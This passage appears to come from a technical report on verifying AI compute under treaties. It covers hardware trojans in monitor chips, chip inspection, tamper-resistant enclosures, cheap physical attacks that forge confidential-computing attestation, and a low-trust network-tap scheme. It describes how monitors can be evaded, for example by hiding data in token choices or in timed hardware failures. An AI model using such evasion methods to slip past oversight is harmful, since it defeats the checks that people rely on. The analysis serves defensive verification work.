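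To show what an attacker could do with these pairs, Dorschel and colleagues designed altered versions of Ibex, the open RISC-V core that OpenTitan uses. Replacing two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. Any program could then read keys meant only for the firmware. The altered chips exist only as layouts. Because this simple trojan is always active, testing a single forbidden operation would expose it. A trojan that waited for a secret trigger would need many more replacements.

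Designers can remedy this before manufacture by forbidding the layout software from using any of the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. An attacker could still insert one of these cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. In the 28 nm Ibex, this restriction increased area by 0.013% and power use by 0.022%, and worsened timing by 0.047%. With an open PDK, designers could find the look-alike cells from the library files, without photographing a chip.

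Dorschel and colleagues doubt that better microscopes alone would solve the problem, because the cells become more alike as they shrink. They expect the problem to be even worse on newer processes. This is a good reason to make the monitor on an older process, even if the accelerator beside it uses the latest one.

A factory can also change what a circuit does by altering its transistors' doping (the impurities added to control how they conduct) without changing the shapes that ordinary images show. Researchers have since developed electron microscopy methods that make differences in doping visible. Dorschel and colleagues expect these methods to be expensive and difficult to use across a whole chip, so auditors might reserve them for a few critical circuits, such as the noise source that generates a monitor's keys.

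### Functional and side-channel tests

In a functional test, auditors give the chip inputs and check its outputs. In a side-channel test for trojans, they compare signals such as the chip's power use with those expected from an unaltered chip. Both tests are cheap and leave the chip intact, so auditors can test every chip they receive. Dorschel and colleagues recommend running both routinely, but only in addition to imaging, because an attacker can make a trojan's trigger so rare that realistic tests never activate it.

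Normal differences between chips can also hide small additions. bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* introduces a mostly open security chip that TSMC makes on a 22 nm process. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) explains that someone could add a few kilobytes of memory to this chip without changing its size, and that any change in power use would be within manufacturing tolerances. If the memory became active only after a secret sequence of commands, a software search would be very unlikely to find it.

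Factories test almost every chip with a scan chain, an extra path that links the chip's registers together. The tester loads a pattern of bits through the chain, runs the logic on it and reads out the result. Scan tests are good at finding broken gates, but an attacker can add circuits that produce correct outputs during a scan and behave differently at other times.

Buyers can rarely run these tests. Manufacturers keep the test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain before sale, because the chain could let an attacker read everything stored on the chip. Huang suggests letting the buyer run the test and then permanently disable the chain. Auditors could test a monitor and disable its scan chain in the same way before anyone loads its keys.

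### Infrared inspection

The extra circuits needed to fool a scan test take up space, and infrared light can reveal them. Silicon is opaque to visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths of around 1,000 nm. Huang (2023) introduced Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) inspection, which shines light of about 1,050 nm into the back of a chip and photographs the circuits with a slightly modified digital camera. It works on a chip already soldered to a board, as long as the back of the silicon faces up and is exposed.

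bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, from 2024, describes an automated machine that photographs a whole chip in infrared in minutes, taking seconds per square millimeter. *Open-IRIS* is a published design for a similar machine that costs less than $1,000 to build. X-ray imaging can show far more detail without damaging the chip, but it requires a particle accelerator and takes about three hours to image 20 cubic microns.

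Infrared imaging cannot show individual transistors because the wavelength is too long. Open-IRIS resolves details no smaller than 3.47 microns. Huang's machine records 4.75 pixels per micron, so a small gate on a 22 nm chip covers only a few pixels. A better microscope would help but not solve the problem. APS Physics' *Zooming in on Failures* describes a laboratory instrument in Singapore that resolved 100 nm features inside silicon, which are still larger than the vias in a 28 nm cell.

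Inspectors can learn less about chips with smaller features. On a 130 nm chip, Huang thinks they have a reasonable chance of counting all the gates. At 22 nm, they can rule out more than a couple of dozen extra flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. On the most advanced chips, hidden logic might need hundreds of gates before they could reliably detect it. They cannot see individual wires on any of these chips.

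Huang therefore recommends combining infrared images with scan tests. If an attacker replaced two cells, as in the altered Ibex, the logic would give wrong answers in a thorough scan test. To make the chip pass, the attacker would have to add more circuits, which might be visible in infrared. Huang says the combination gives high confidence but not proof, because neither the images nor the test patterns cover every possibility.

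The memory blocks in the Baochip-1x are large enough to count in an infrared image, and their number matches the published source code. An attacker who could use only the foundry's standard memory blocks could not hide an extra one. A foundry insider might be able to add a few dozen bytes to an existing block. That would be enough to hold a copy of a 32-byte encryption key, but the insider would also have to hide the logic that stole and used the key.

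Designers have to plan for this kind of inspection. Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* advertises a chip package made for such inspection. Huang also recommends polishing the back of the silicon to a mirror finish, because the small ridges left by ordinary grinding blur the image.

### How many chips to sample

Electron microscopy destroys the chips it examines, so auditors can use it only on a sample. If an attacker has altered a fraction f of a large delivery, the probability that a random sample of n chips contains no altered chips is (1 − f)ⁿ.

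If an attacker altered 1% of the chips in a delivery, the probability that a random sample of 300 would contain no altered chips is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. If all 300 are clean, the auditors can therefore be about 95% confident that the attacker altered less than 1% of the delivery. For another small fraction f, the required sample at the same confidence is roughly 3/f, so ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000 chips.

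Auditors who recognize only half of the altered chips they examine need a sample of about 600 to reach the same confidence. Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to photograph their 28 nm chip. At that rate, ten microscopes would take about 45 days to photograph 300 small monitors.

Sampling more chips does not help if the inspection method cannot detect the change. If an attacker alters the masks to replace a buffer with an identical-looking inverter, all 300 chips will contain the change and the auditors will miss it in every one. For changes made at the masks or earlier, auditors would do better to examine a few chips very thoroughly.

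Random sampling also fails when an attacker targets only a few chips. If 5 chips out of 100,000 contain a trojan, a sample of 300 has only about a 1.5% chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditors would have to destroy about 45,000 chips.

Rare trojans are a greater danger to the owner of the chips than to a verifier checking a cap on training compute. Five altered monitors would hardly matter to the verifier, because five H100s running at peak speed would need more than 300 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. But the owner might have a copy of the same model on thousands of machines, and a single altered monitor could leak it.

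Altering a few chips is harder than altering all of them. The same masks print every chip, so an attacker who wants to alter only a few has to pay for another set of masks, edit finished chips one at a time, or swap in different chips during delivery. Infrared inspection could catch a crude swap because it can cover the whole delivery. At five minutes per chip, ten machines running around the clock could photograph 100,000 chips in about five weeks. Auditors should also choose their samples for electron microscopy after the chips arrive, so that the supplier cannot send them only clean ones.

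### FPGAs and voting

Auditors could avoid some of this work by using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many similar logic blocks that the buyer configures after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the guarantee processor's logic on one. The parties could publish the configuration, and the chip's regular structure might make physical changes easier to spot.

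An FPGA also makes it harder for a trojan to target the signing circuit, because the manufacturer does not know when making the chip which blocks will hold that circuit. The buyer can load different configurations that do the same job, so a trojan that would work with one configuration might be useless with the next.

An FPGA is fast enough for some monitoring work. One FPGA that Huang used could easily run a simple 32-bit RISC-V processor at 100 MHz, compared with 62 MHz for Basilisk, which has a more complex core. The main drawback is price. Precursor, an earlier security device, was expensive to build because it used an FPGA, and Huang developed infrared inspection partly so that devices could use a cheaper dedicated chip that users could still inspect.

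FPGAs reduce the need to inspect silicon but don't remove it, because the circuits that load their configuration are still fixed at the factory. An attacker who put a trojan in those circuits would know exactly where it was. Someone also has to make sure that nobody replaces the agreed configuration later.

Another option is to buy guarantee processors from several manufacturers, give them all the same instructions and compare their outputs. Petrie and Aarne propose using three, with the majority deciding when they disagree. If one chip reported 10²⁵ operations and the other two reported 10²⁶, the device would use 10²⁶. To falsify the result, an attacker would have to compromise two chips in the same way. This protection depends on the suppliers being independent. If all three used the same foundry, a dishonest employee there could still compromise their chips.

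Voting protects the accuracy of a report, but not the secrecy of the data behind it. If all three chips can read the model weights, one compromised chip may be enough to leak them, so adding suppliers gives a spy more opportunities. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a single compromised processor could sabotage the accelerator. A two-chip system is especially vulnerable because it would have to stop whenever the chips disagreed. These risks are smaller if the chips receive only summaries of the workload and cannot shut anything down.

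### Whether publication helps attackers

Publishing a design can help attackers. An attacker who had a monitor's layout would know where to aim a laser or place a probe in a laboratory. Petrie and Aarne note that makers of tamper-resistant hardware commonly rely on secrecy, and that attackers have more of an advantage in this field than in cryptography.

Secrecy is much less useful against trojans. The foundry already has the complete layout, and so does anyone who has broken into its servers. Auditors can't compare photographs of the chip with the layout unless they have it too. They also need the scan-test patterns, and information about the cell library helps them avoid look-alike cells. Publication clearly helps auditors more than attackers when the goal is to detect changes made in a factory.

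Under a treaty, the rival government's laboratories would inspect the monitor before accepting it, and might later try to defeat the copies installed in their own country. Restricting the files to official inspectors would still give these laboratories access. It would exclude smugglers and criminals, but also independent researchers. Dorschel and colleagues were able to find the look-alike cells because Puschner and colleagues had published their images and a simplified version of their layouts.

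The parties can still keep private keys secret, and avoid announcing in advance which chips will go to the laboratory, without weakening the audit. It is harder to decide whether to keep the layout of the tamper sensors secret, because the layout would help an attacker avoid the sensors, but inspectors need it to confirm that the sensors work.

Companies that sell closed accelerators also have a commercial reason to keep their designs secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure might harm these companies less than they fear, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips. Buyers might also trust the product more if they could inspect its design.

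## Protecting installed hardware from tampering

Auditors can vouch only for a chip's condition at the time they examined it. The prover then installs the rest of the delivery in its own building, where its engineers may have unsupervised access to the chips for years. They could open a monitor and copy its signing key, or cut its connection to the accelerator and feed it false data. FlexHEG's secure enclosure is meant to prevent such tampering or reveal attempts at it.

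### Which claims each enclosure supports

A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see whether someone has opened it. If inspectors seal a device in January and find the enclosure intact in June, the verifier can rely on the reports the device signed in between. If the enclosure is damaged, all of those reports are in doubt, so longer gaps between inspections put more reports at risk.

A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an intrusion as it happens and responds immediately, without an inspector. It can erase the device's keys so that nobody can use them to forge reports, and it can disable the accelerator.

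| Claim | Tamper-evident casing | Casing that erases keys and data | Casing that also disables the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's training run stayed under the cap | Yes, after an inspection | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody has copied the model weights from the device | Only after an inspection, which cannot undo a theft | Yes, if it erases them in time | Yes, if it erases them in time |
| These accelerators will obey the cap next year | No | No, because they still work without the keys | Yes |

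Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evident enclosures could be faster and simpler to build, because they probably don't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. But these enclosures only deter states that care about being caught.

### Seals, cameras and sensors

Nuclear inspectors use tamper-evident seals and round-the-clock cameras, and Petrie and Aarne expect both to be fairly simple to adapt for data centers, most of which already have cameras. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but an operator would struggle to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without anyone noticing.

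A tamper-responsive enclosure needs sensors in its walls. One common type is a conductive mesh, a wire that winds back and forth through the wall. A circuit measures the wire's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through the wall. Another method sends radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and detects changes in their reflections. Engineers have tested one such prototype only with metal probes, so it might miss probes made of other materials.

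Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot disable the whole system by attacking a single point.

The sensors also need a battery, because otherwise an attacker could unplug the device before opening it. The designers then have to decide what the device does when the battery runs down. If it erases its keys, an accelerator left too long in a warehouse will look as if someone has attacked it. If it does nothing, an attacker can wait until the battery is empty and then open the device.

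### Keys that depend on the casing

A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids the battery problem by deriving a key from tiny manufacturing differences in the device. In one common type, memory cells settle into a pattern of zeros and ones at power-on that is particular to that chip. An enclosure could similarly derive a key from the electrical properties of its mesh. There is no stored key to steal when the power is off, and cutting the mesh changes the measurements needed to recreate the key.

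PUFs have drawbacks too. Recreating the key can take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds, so a PUF alone might react too slowly to an attack on a running device. The key also travels through wires and registers when the device uses it, and a well-equipped laboratory could try to read it there. Designers could place those wires so that nobody can reach them without destroying the PUF.

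A PUF will disable an accelerator only if the accelerator needs something that the PUF's key decrypts, such as its firmware. But every accelerator of the same model can run the same firmware, so if one of the manufacturer's employees leaked an unencrypted copy, a state could use it on all its chips of that model. Settings tuned to each chip would be harder to replace, though an attacker who obtained the tuning procedure could recreate them too.

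### Disablement and false alarms

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to destroy an accelerator when its sensors detect tampering:

- Capacitors can send a damaging voltage through the chip. This requires no change to the accelerator's own silicon, so it suits retrofits.
- Antifuses are tiny links that a high voltage connects permanently. Thousands or millions of them, spread across the chip, could stop it from working, but the accelerator's designer would have to build them in.
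- Nanothermite, a material that releases intense heat when ignited, could burn critical parts of the chip. This is the most experimental option.

A tamper response that destroys hardware would be dangerous if a rival could trigger it remotely. Petrie and colleagues therefore keep it completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that a rival cannot exploit a flaw in the processor's firmware to destroy a country's data centers. A saboteur inside the building could still trigger it by drilling into a casing.

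False alarms are a more ordinary risk. If each accelerator's enclosure gave a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would still have about 100 a year, or one every three or four days. If each alarm destroyed a $30,000 accelerator, the operator would lose $3 million a year. That is only 0.1% of what the chips cost, but each alarm could also interrupt a training run.

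False alarms also make tampering easier to hide. If the parties expect about 100 false alarms a year, chance alone will often move the total up or down by ten. A state could break into ten devices and blame faulty sensors. To detect this, the parties would have to inspect every device that had triggered, even though most would not have been tampered with.

False alarms do much less harm if the enclosure only erases its keys, because inspectors can examine the device and load new ones. But someone has to notice that the enclosure has triggered. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that the verifier investigate any accelerator that stops sending it.

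### How much to put inside one enclosure

The boundary could surround a single chip, a server tray, a rack or a whole building.

| Boundary | Heat | Repair | Accelerators exposed by one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Must pass through a very thin casing | Replace one accelerator | 1 |
| Tray | Air or coolant crosses the boundary | Replace the tray | Several |
| Rack | About 86 kW for 72 accelerators | Include spares, or let inspectors supervise repairs | 72 in an NVL72 |
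| Building | Existing cooling works | Technicians come and go every day | All of them |

Cooling is hardest at the chip. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 W, about as much as a toaster. A casing between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the casing also contains the cooling plate, air or liquid has to pass through its wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering air openings with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, and using radio sensors to check the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no coolant would have to cross the wall.

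The need for repairs is a reason to keep sealed enclosures small. If 5% of accelerators failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have only a 2.5% chance of getting through its first year without a failure, and would lose about 13 accelerators in four years. The operator could include spares in the sealed rack and leave failed chips in place. This is easier in Nvidia's NVL72, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU networks, where the chips form a grid and one failure disrupts the routes between others.

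The manufacturer can add a chip-sized enclosure early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need an advanced tool, such as a focused ion beam, to alter the logic inside. But data leaving the chip would need encryption. With a larger enclosure, more of that traffic can stay unencrypted, though an attacker has more surface in which to find a flaw.

Petrie's embedded off-switches have no enclosure, and Ansari doubts that such tiny blocks have room for defenses against power analysis and voltage attacks. An enclosure, by contrast, can concentrate its defenses in one perimeter.

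For existing accelerators, the tray or rack is probably the best place to add tamper protection. Its standard dimensions would let engineers use one design for many machines, and they could add chip-level protection in later generations.

### What a security certificate shows

FIPS 140, whose current version is FIPS 140-3, is a US government standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. Level 4, the highest, requires a device to detect and respond to physical intrusion. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with this rating in April 2025, all sold by IBM or Private Machines.

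Nobody has publicly broken any of the four devices, though researchers did break an older IBM one. This is hard to reconcile with what an expert told Baker and colleagues, that researchers had broken every hardware security module they got hold of. Perhaps few researchers have got hold of a level 4 device.

A certificate shows that a laboratory found the device met a fixed list of requirements, not how the device would fare against a state with thousands of samples and several years to practice. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost for each additional device. A treaty would depend heavily on that cost, because a state that has learned to open one enclosure still has to open thousands more.

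The certified devices are also poor models for an open enclosure. Their makers publish little about the tamper protection, so a rival government would have to take it on trust. And engineers would have to adapt the designs to the size and heat of an AI accelerator.

### Cheap attacks on confidential computing

In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly defeated confidential computing with inexpensive equipment and physical access to a server. Confidential computing is the obvious substitute for an enclosure, which nobody yet sells for AI accelerators, because it is already built into server processors and recent Nvidia GPUs.

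The first attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on older server memory. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which used a device costing less than 50 euros, at about the same time as researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of the WireTap team then attacked newer machines. They built their equipment for less than $1,000, partly from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) followed with a small device that someone can install in minutes.

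| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment cost | Protections that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia GPU attestation |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Described as low | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

(SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are the companies' names for their confidential computing features.)

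TEE.fail affected Nvidia's GPUs because their attestation depends on the processor beside them. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a verifier checks one signed statement from an Intel processor and another from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's statement with a signing key they had extracted from an Intel machine whose security was up to date. They also presented a genuine GPU statement from a different computer as their own. Their machine passed Nvidia's check while running GPU jobs without protection.

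In response to these results, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also says they are out of scope. Intel (2025) pointed to an optional mode on newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update cannot change the memory encryption in current processors, so these machines will stay vulnerable for as long as they are used.

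*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats Nvidia aims to stop, but includes devices that spy on a server's memory connections. Nvidia relies on Intel and AMD to protect that memory, and both companies exclude attacks by such devices.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." The vendors can reply that they excluded physical attacks in writing years earlier. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers gave up physical resistance to keep overhead very low. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes the resulting arrangement, in which a customer does not trust the cloud company's software but trusts the company not to attack its own machines.

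That may be reasonable for a bank that rents servers from Microsoft, but under a treaty the owner of the building is the party under suspicion.

### Using today's GPUs as verifiers

Attestation from current GPUs is therefore useful mainly when someone other than the prover controls the building. If an AI company rents its accelerators from an independent cloud provider, its engineers cannot easily access the servers physically. If the company or a state owns the data center, a valid attestation is weak evidence on its own.

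Unlike editing circuits with an ion beam, these attacks scale, contrary to Ansari's claim that physical attacks do not. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer who works with confidential computing, puts the time for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes. If the verifier accepts reports from any genuine processor, one stolen key may be enough to forge them. If it accepts only reports from a list of declared processors, the prover has to attack each one. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 processors would take 2,500 hours, or about six working weeks for ten technicians.

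Some operators have responded by certifying who holds the hardware. In an Intel scheme the post describes, a data-center operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. This would not help in a treaty, because the party being checked would be vouching for itself. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends human witnesses to check where the hardware is, which is much closer to an arms inspection. The post also describes research into open hardware with keys based on physically unclonable functions (PUFs), but the signing chip alone is a four-year program.

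In the meantime, inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on whole servers, including the processors and their memory, and check a random sample later. They would have to make sure nobody had stolen the keys before the seals went on. Resetting an Intel processor gives it a new identity, so they could reset each one as they sealed it and then accept only the new identities. Petrie and Aarne also suggest backing up the attestations with independent sensors and with intelligence agencies' searches for signs of cheating.

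Seals would not protect against every attack. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack in which a malicious host forged AMD attestations using software alone.

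## Verifying compute when neither side trusts the other's chips

Seals and sensors are useful only if both sides trust the device they protect. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that rival states are unlikely to trust the same device soon. Cankaya recommends that researchers stop prioritizing processors that both rivals could trust. Instead, each side would use computers it trusts, and they would check each other's results.

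### The argument against a shared chip

Cankaya argues that nobody can prove a chip has no hidden functions, and gives the example of a trojan made only by changing the doping of some transistors. He calls it nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. This slightly overstates the difficulty, because newer imaging methods reveal doping.

A trustworthy processor would also need trustworthy parts around it. Any device that reads an optical cable needs a transceiver, which contains its own complex signal processor. According to Cankaya, securing the supply chain for such a part takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one country has to trust it.

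Cankaya also wants equipment that can be installed in existing data centers within weeks or months, which rules out waiting for a new AI chip. The equipment should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

The rest of the case comes from nuclear arms control. Cankaya says researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. Cankaya also quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system."

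### Thirty years of nuclear information barriers

Before a country dismantles a warhead, an inspector may want to confirm that it is real. Measuring its radiation would help but could also reveal secrets of its design. An information barrier is a device that measures the radiation, hides the data and displays only "pass" or "fail". The host has to be sure that nothing leaks, and the inspector that the result is true. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes a warning that a host who builds the machine and controls the inspection site could make it show a green light every time.

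Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reviewed the prototypes. These are some of them:

| System | Processor | Clock speed | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Intel 186 and an FPGA | 6–25 MHz | Custom |
| AMS/IB | Intel 386 and 486 | 25 and 66 MHz | DOS and Windows |
| TRIS | 586-class PC processor | Not listed | DOS |
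| UK-Norway | ATmega 2560 microcontroller | 16 MHz | Custom, open source |
| IBX | Xilinx Zynq, which includes an FPGA | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe system code and custom software |

Kütt and Glaser concluded that no system had ever satisfied both the host, who would have to allow measurements on secret items, and the inspector, who would have to be confident in the outcome, perhaps after taking the equipment away to examine it. Inspections under the New START treaty used much simpler equipment. Inspectors could bring only basic neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. They tested the counters by checking that they responded to a radioactive source.

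The UK and Norway came closest to a jointly trusted design. They began developing an information barrier together in 2007 (NORSAR, 2012). According to a UK government account, the team used cobalt-60 as a stand-in for weapons material so that both countries could discuss every technical problem freely. In June 2009 they tested two jointly designed prototypes at a mock dismantlement site in Norway (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). Norway played the nuclear-armed host, and the UK played the inspecting state without nuclear weapons.

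The project's first type of device could confirm the presence of cobalt-60. A second type was designed to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. It used an 8-bit microcontroller, and the team published its software and circuit diagrams. Two governments thus designed and tested a simple, open device together, but they were allies, and they tested it without a real warhead. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* (2015) still listed information barriers as an area of research.

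Kütt and Glaser built IBX II, a nuclear inspection system, around an Apple IIe, which has an even simpler processor. Its 6502 chip dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Kütt told Princeton Engineering that "scientists can literally check every transistor in the circuit." The chip's age also helps, because a manufacturer in the 1970s could hardly have planted a backdoor for an inspection system that nobody had yet designed.

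The old computer was fast enough to record 262,144 radiation events in two to three minutes, sort them into 12 energy ranges and compare the totals with a stored template. The researchers used cobalt-60 as the valid item and added a weak cesium-137 source to make an invalid one. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of results did not overlap.

That showed that a 6502 could do the job, but two governments might still not accept it. Someone could make a counterfeit 6502 today, and Kütt and Glaser had not yet tested ways of confirming a chip's circuits or age. Their machine also needed other components, including a modern power module and a chip to digitize the detector's signal.

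This history is good evidence that governments should not count on a mutually trusted chip within a few years. It is weaker evidence that nobody could ever build one, because most of the failed systems used commercial PC processors or complex software. In *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser (2021) drew a different lesson from Cankaya's and called for a common set of intensively tested open hardware and software. Other researchers avoided electronics. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a method that conceals a warhead's design with a physical version of a hash.

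AI monitoring also needs far more speed than a radiation test. A 6502 running at 1 MHz could not keep up with a single 100-gigabit network link, which carries 12,500 bytes per clock tick. Caliptra, the open root of trust, is small by modern standards but has roughly 8,000 times as many transistors as a 6502.

### Splitters and hashes

Cankaya's alternative requires both sides to trust only parts that contain no digital logic. The most important of these is the optical splitter. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibers fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. The splitter copies a signal without processing it, and either side can examine the device under a microscope. The two sides would also inspect the one-way optical links and the enclosures.

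The verifier installs a network tap, built from chips it trusts, on the cable between a group of AI servers and the outside world. The tap reads all the traffic and sends the verifier only hashes of it. The traffic includes customers' messages, so the prover has to make sure that the tap sends nothing else. A splitter on the tap's outgoing cable gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends, and the prover recalculates the hashes from its own records to check that they match.

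A malicious tap could also signal through the timing or wavelength of its light. To prevent this, the prover passes the hashes through its own relay, which converts them to electrical signals and then retransmits them as light at times the prover controls. The relay might change the hashes, so a second splitter sends a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's tap.

The prover has secrets to smuggle out too, such as the results of a forbidden job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway designed to make this harder. A prover could hide a message in the fields of a network packet's header that the sender can choose freely, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.

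If either side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides generate them jointly. Each picks a number, sends the other a hash of it, and reveals the number only after both hashes have arrived. They then combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, if the prover picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result would be 1101, though the numbers used in practice would be much longer. Neither side can steer the result, because each has to commit before seeing the other's choice.

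### One request from prompt to verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarize an apartment lease, and a treaty allows the company to run only approved models.

1. The request reaches the data center, where a server removes its internet encryption. It passes through the gateway to the AI servers.
2. The model writes a summary, which leaves by the same route.
3. The verifier's tap hashes the traffic in fixed groups of packets. It can't tell where the lease ends and another customer's data begins.
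4. The hashes go to both sides, which store them and note when they arrived. The prover confirms that they are correct.
5. The prover keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes contains. Suppose that it places the lease summary in hashes 5,001 to 5,040.
6. Weeks later, the verifier randomly picks that stretch and sends the challenge through a one-way link into a sealed room at the data center.
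7. The prover supplies the original traffic, the model and the settings it used.
8. Three computers in the room, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, each check that the traffic matches the hashes. Each then runs the request through the model again.
9. Each computer compares its answer with the recorded one and checks that the model is on the approved list.
10. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, a short message such as "5,001 to 5,040 passed" leaves the room, and both sides receive a copy.

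The prover fails outright if it cannot produce traffic that matches the hashes. If the recomputed answer differs, the declared model or settings may be false, or the equipment may be faulty. If the three computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the parties investigate.

Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which may themselves contain trojans. Cankaya would have a small trusted computer give each fast chip the inputs but not the answer the prover claimed, so a compromised chip can't simply return that answer. But the prover might have hidden the answer in the original prompt, in a code that a trojan could recognize. The three computers therefore need fast chips from different suppliers, so that one trojan cannot affect all three.

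The sealed room would be unnecessary if zero-knowledge proofs became efficient enough. Such a proof lets the prover show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the private data. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, three GPUs could produce more than 300 proofs a day, enough for a useful random sample. Frontier models would take more computation to check, and current proofs do not reproduce the exact rounding of an AI chip.

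### When the same calculation gives different results

Rounding affects ordinary recomputation too. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and a change in the order can slightly change a model's output.

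A verifier who accepts small differences gives the prover room to hide data by choosing between words that the model considers about equally likely. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover could leak 0.1 bits per token this way, even with good statistical checks. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 megabits per second. At that rate, the prover could leak a 1-terabyte model in less than three days.

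Exact recomputation would close this gap. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models repeatedly with two common software packages and found that the results matched bit for bit under the same conditions, including GPU type, software version, number format, how the model is divided among chips, and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the prover would need to log only one extra number per pass through the model.

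The verifier does not need the same GPUs as the prover. Cankaya wrote a program that emulates several types of Nvidia GPU on ordinary processors, and it reproduced every bit of a full pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. The main exception was some software for compressed models that adds results in whatever order they arrive, so a prover would have to avoid such software. The emulator is a proof of concept that nobody has optimized for speed, and the experiments covered inference, not training.

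*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a more tolerant test, in which the prover doesn't have to match every bit. The verifier measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output token and treats whatever the computation can't predict as possible hidden data. The better the prediction, the less data the prover can hide.

### What the taps would miss

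Taps only work at data centers the verifier knows about, and Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared chips out of scope. A treaty would therefore also need chip registries, intelligence and inspections.

Even at a declared site, a forbidden job can still run. The taps only make it hard to get the results out, which seriously hinders someone stealing a large model but not someone who needs a short answer. The prover could, for example, interrupt a response at a chosen word and blame a hardware failure. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 96 such failures a day, the number they expect in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, could carry about 1,000 bits, or roughly one sentence. That could be enough to convey which of two secret weapon designs worked better.

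Power meters might help detect a hidden job. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a verifier who reruns the declared work on its own hardware, measures the energy used, and compares this with the prover's consumption. No verifier can make this comparison yet. The energy needed per operation depends on the accelerator, firmware and cooling, and the prover can choose an efficient way to run its hidden work.

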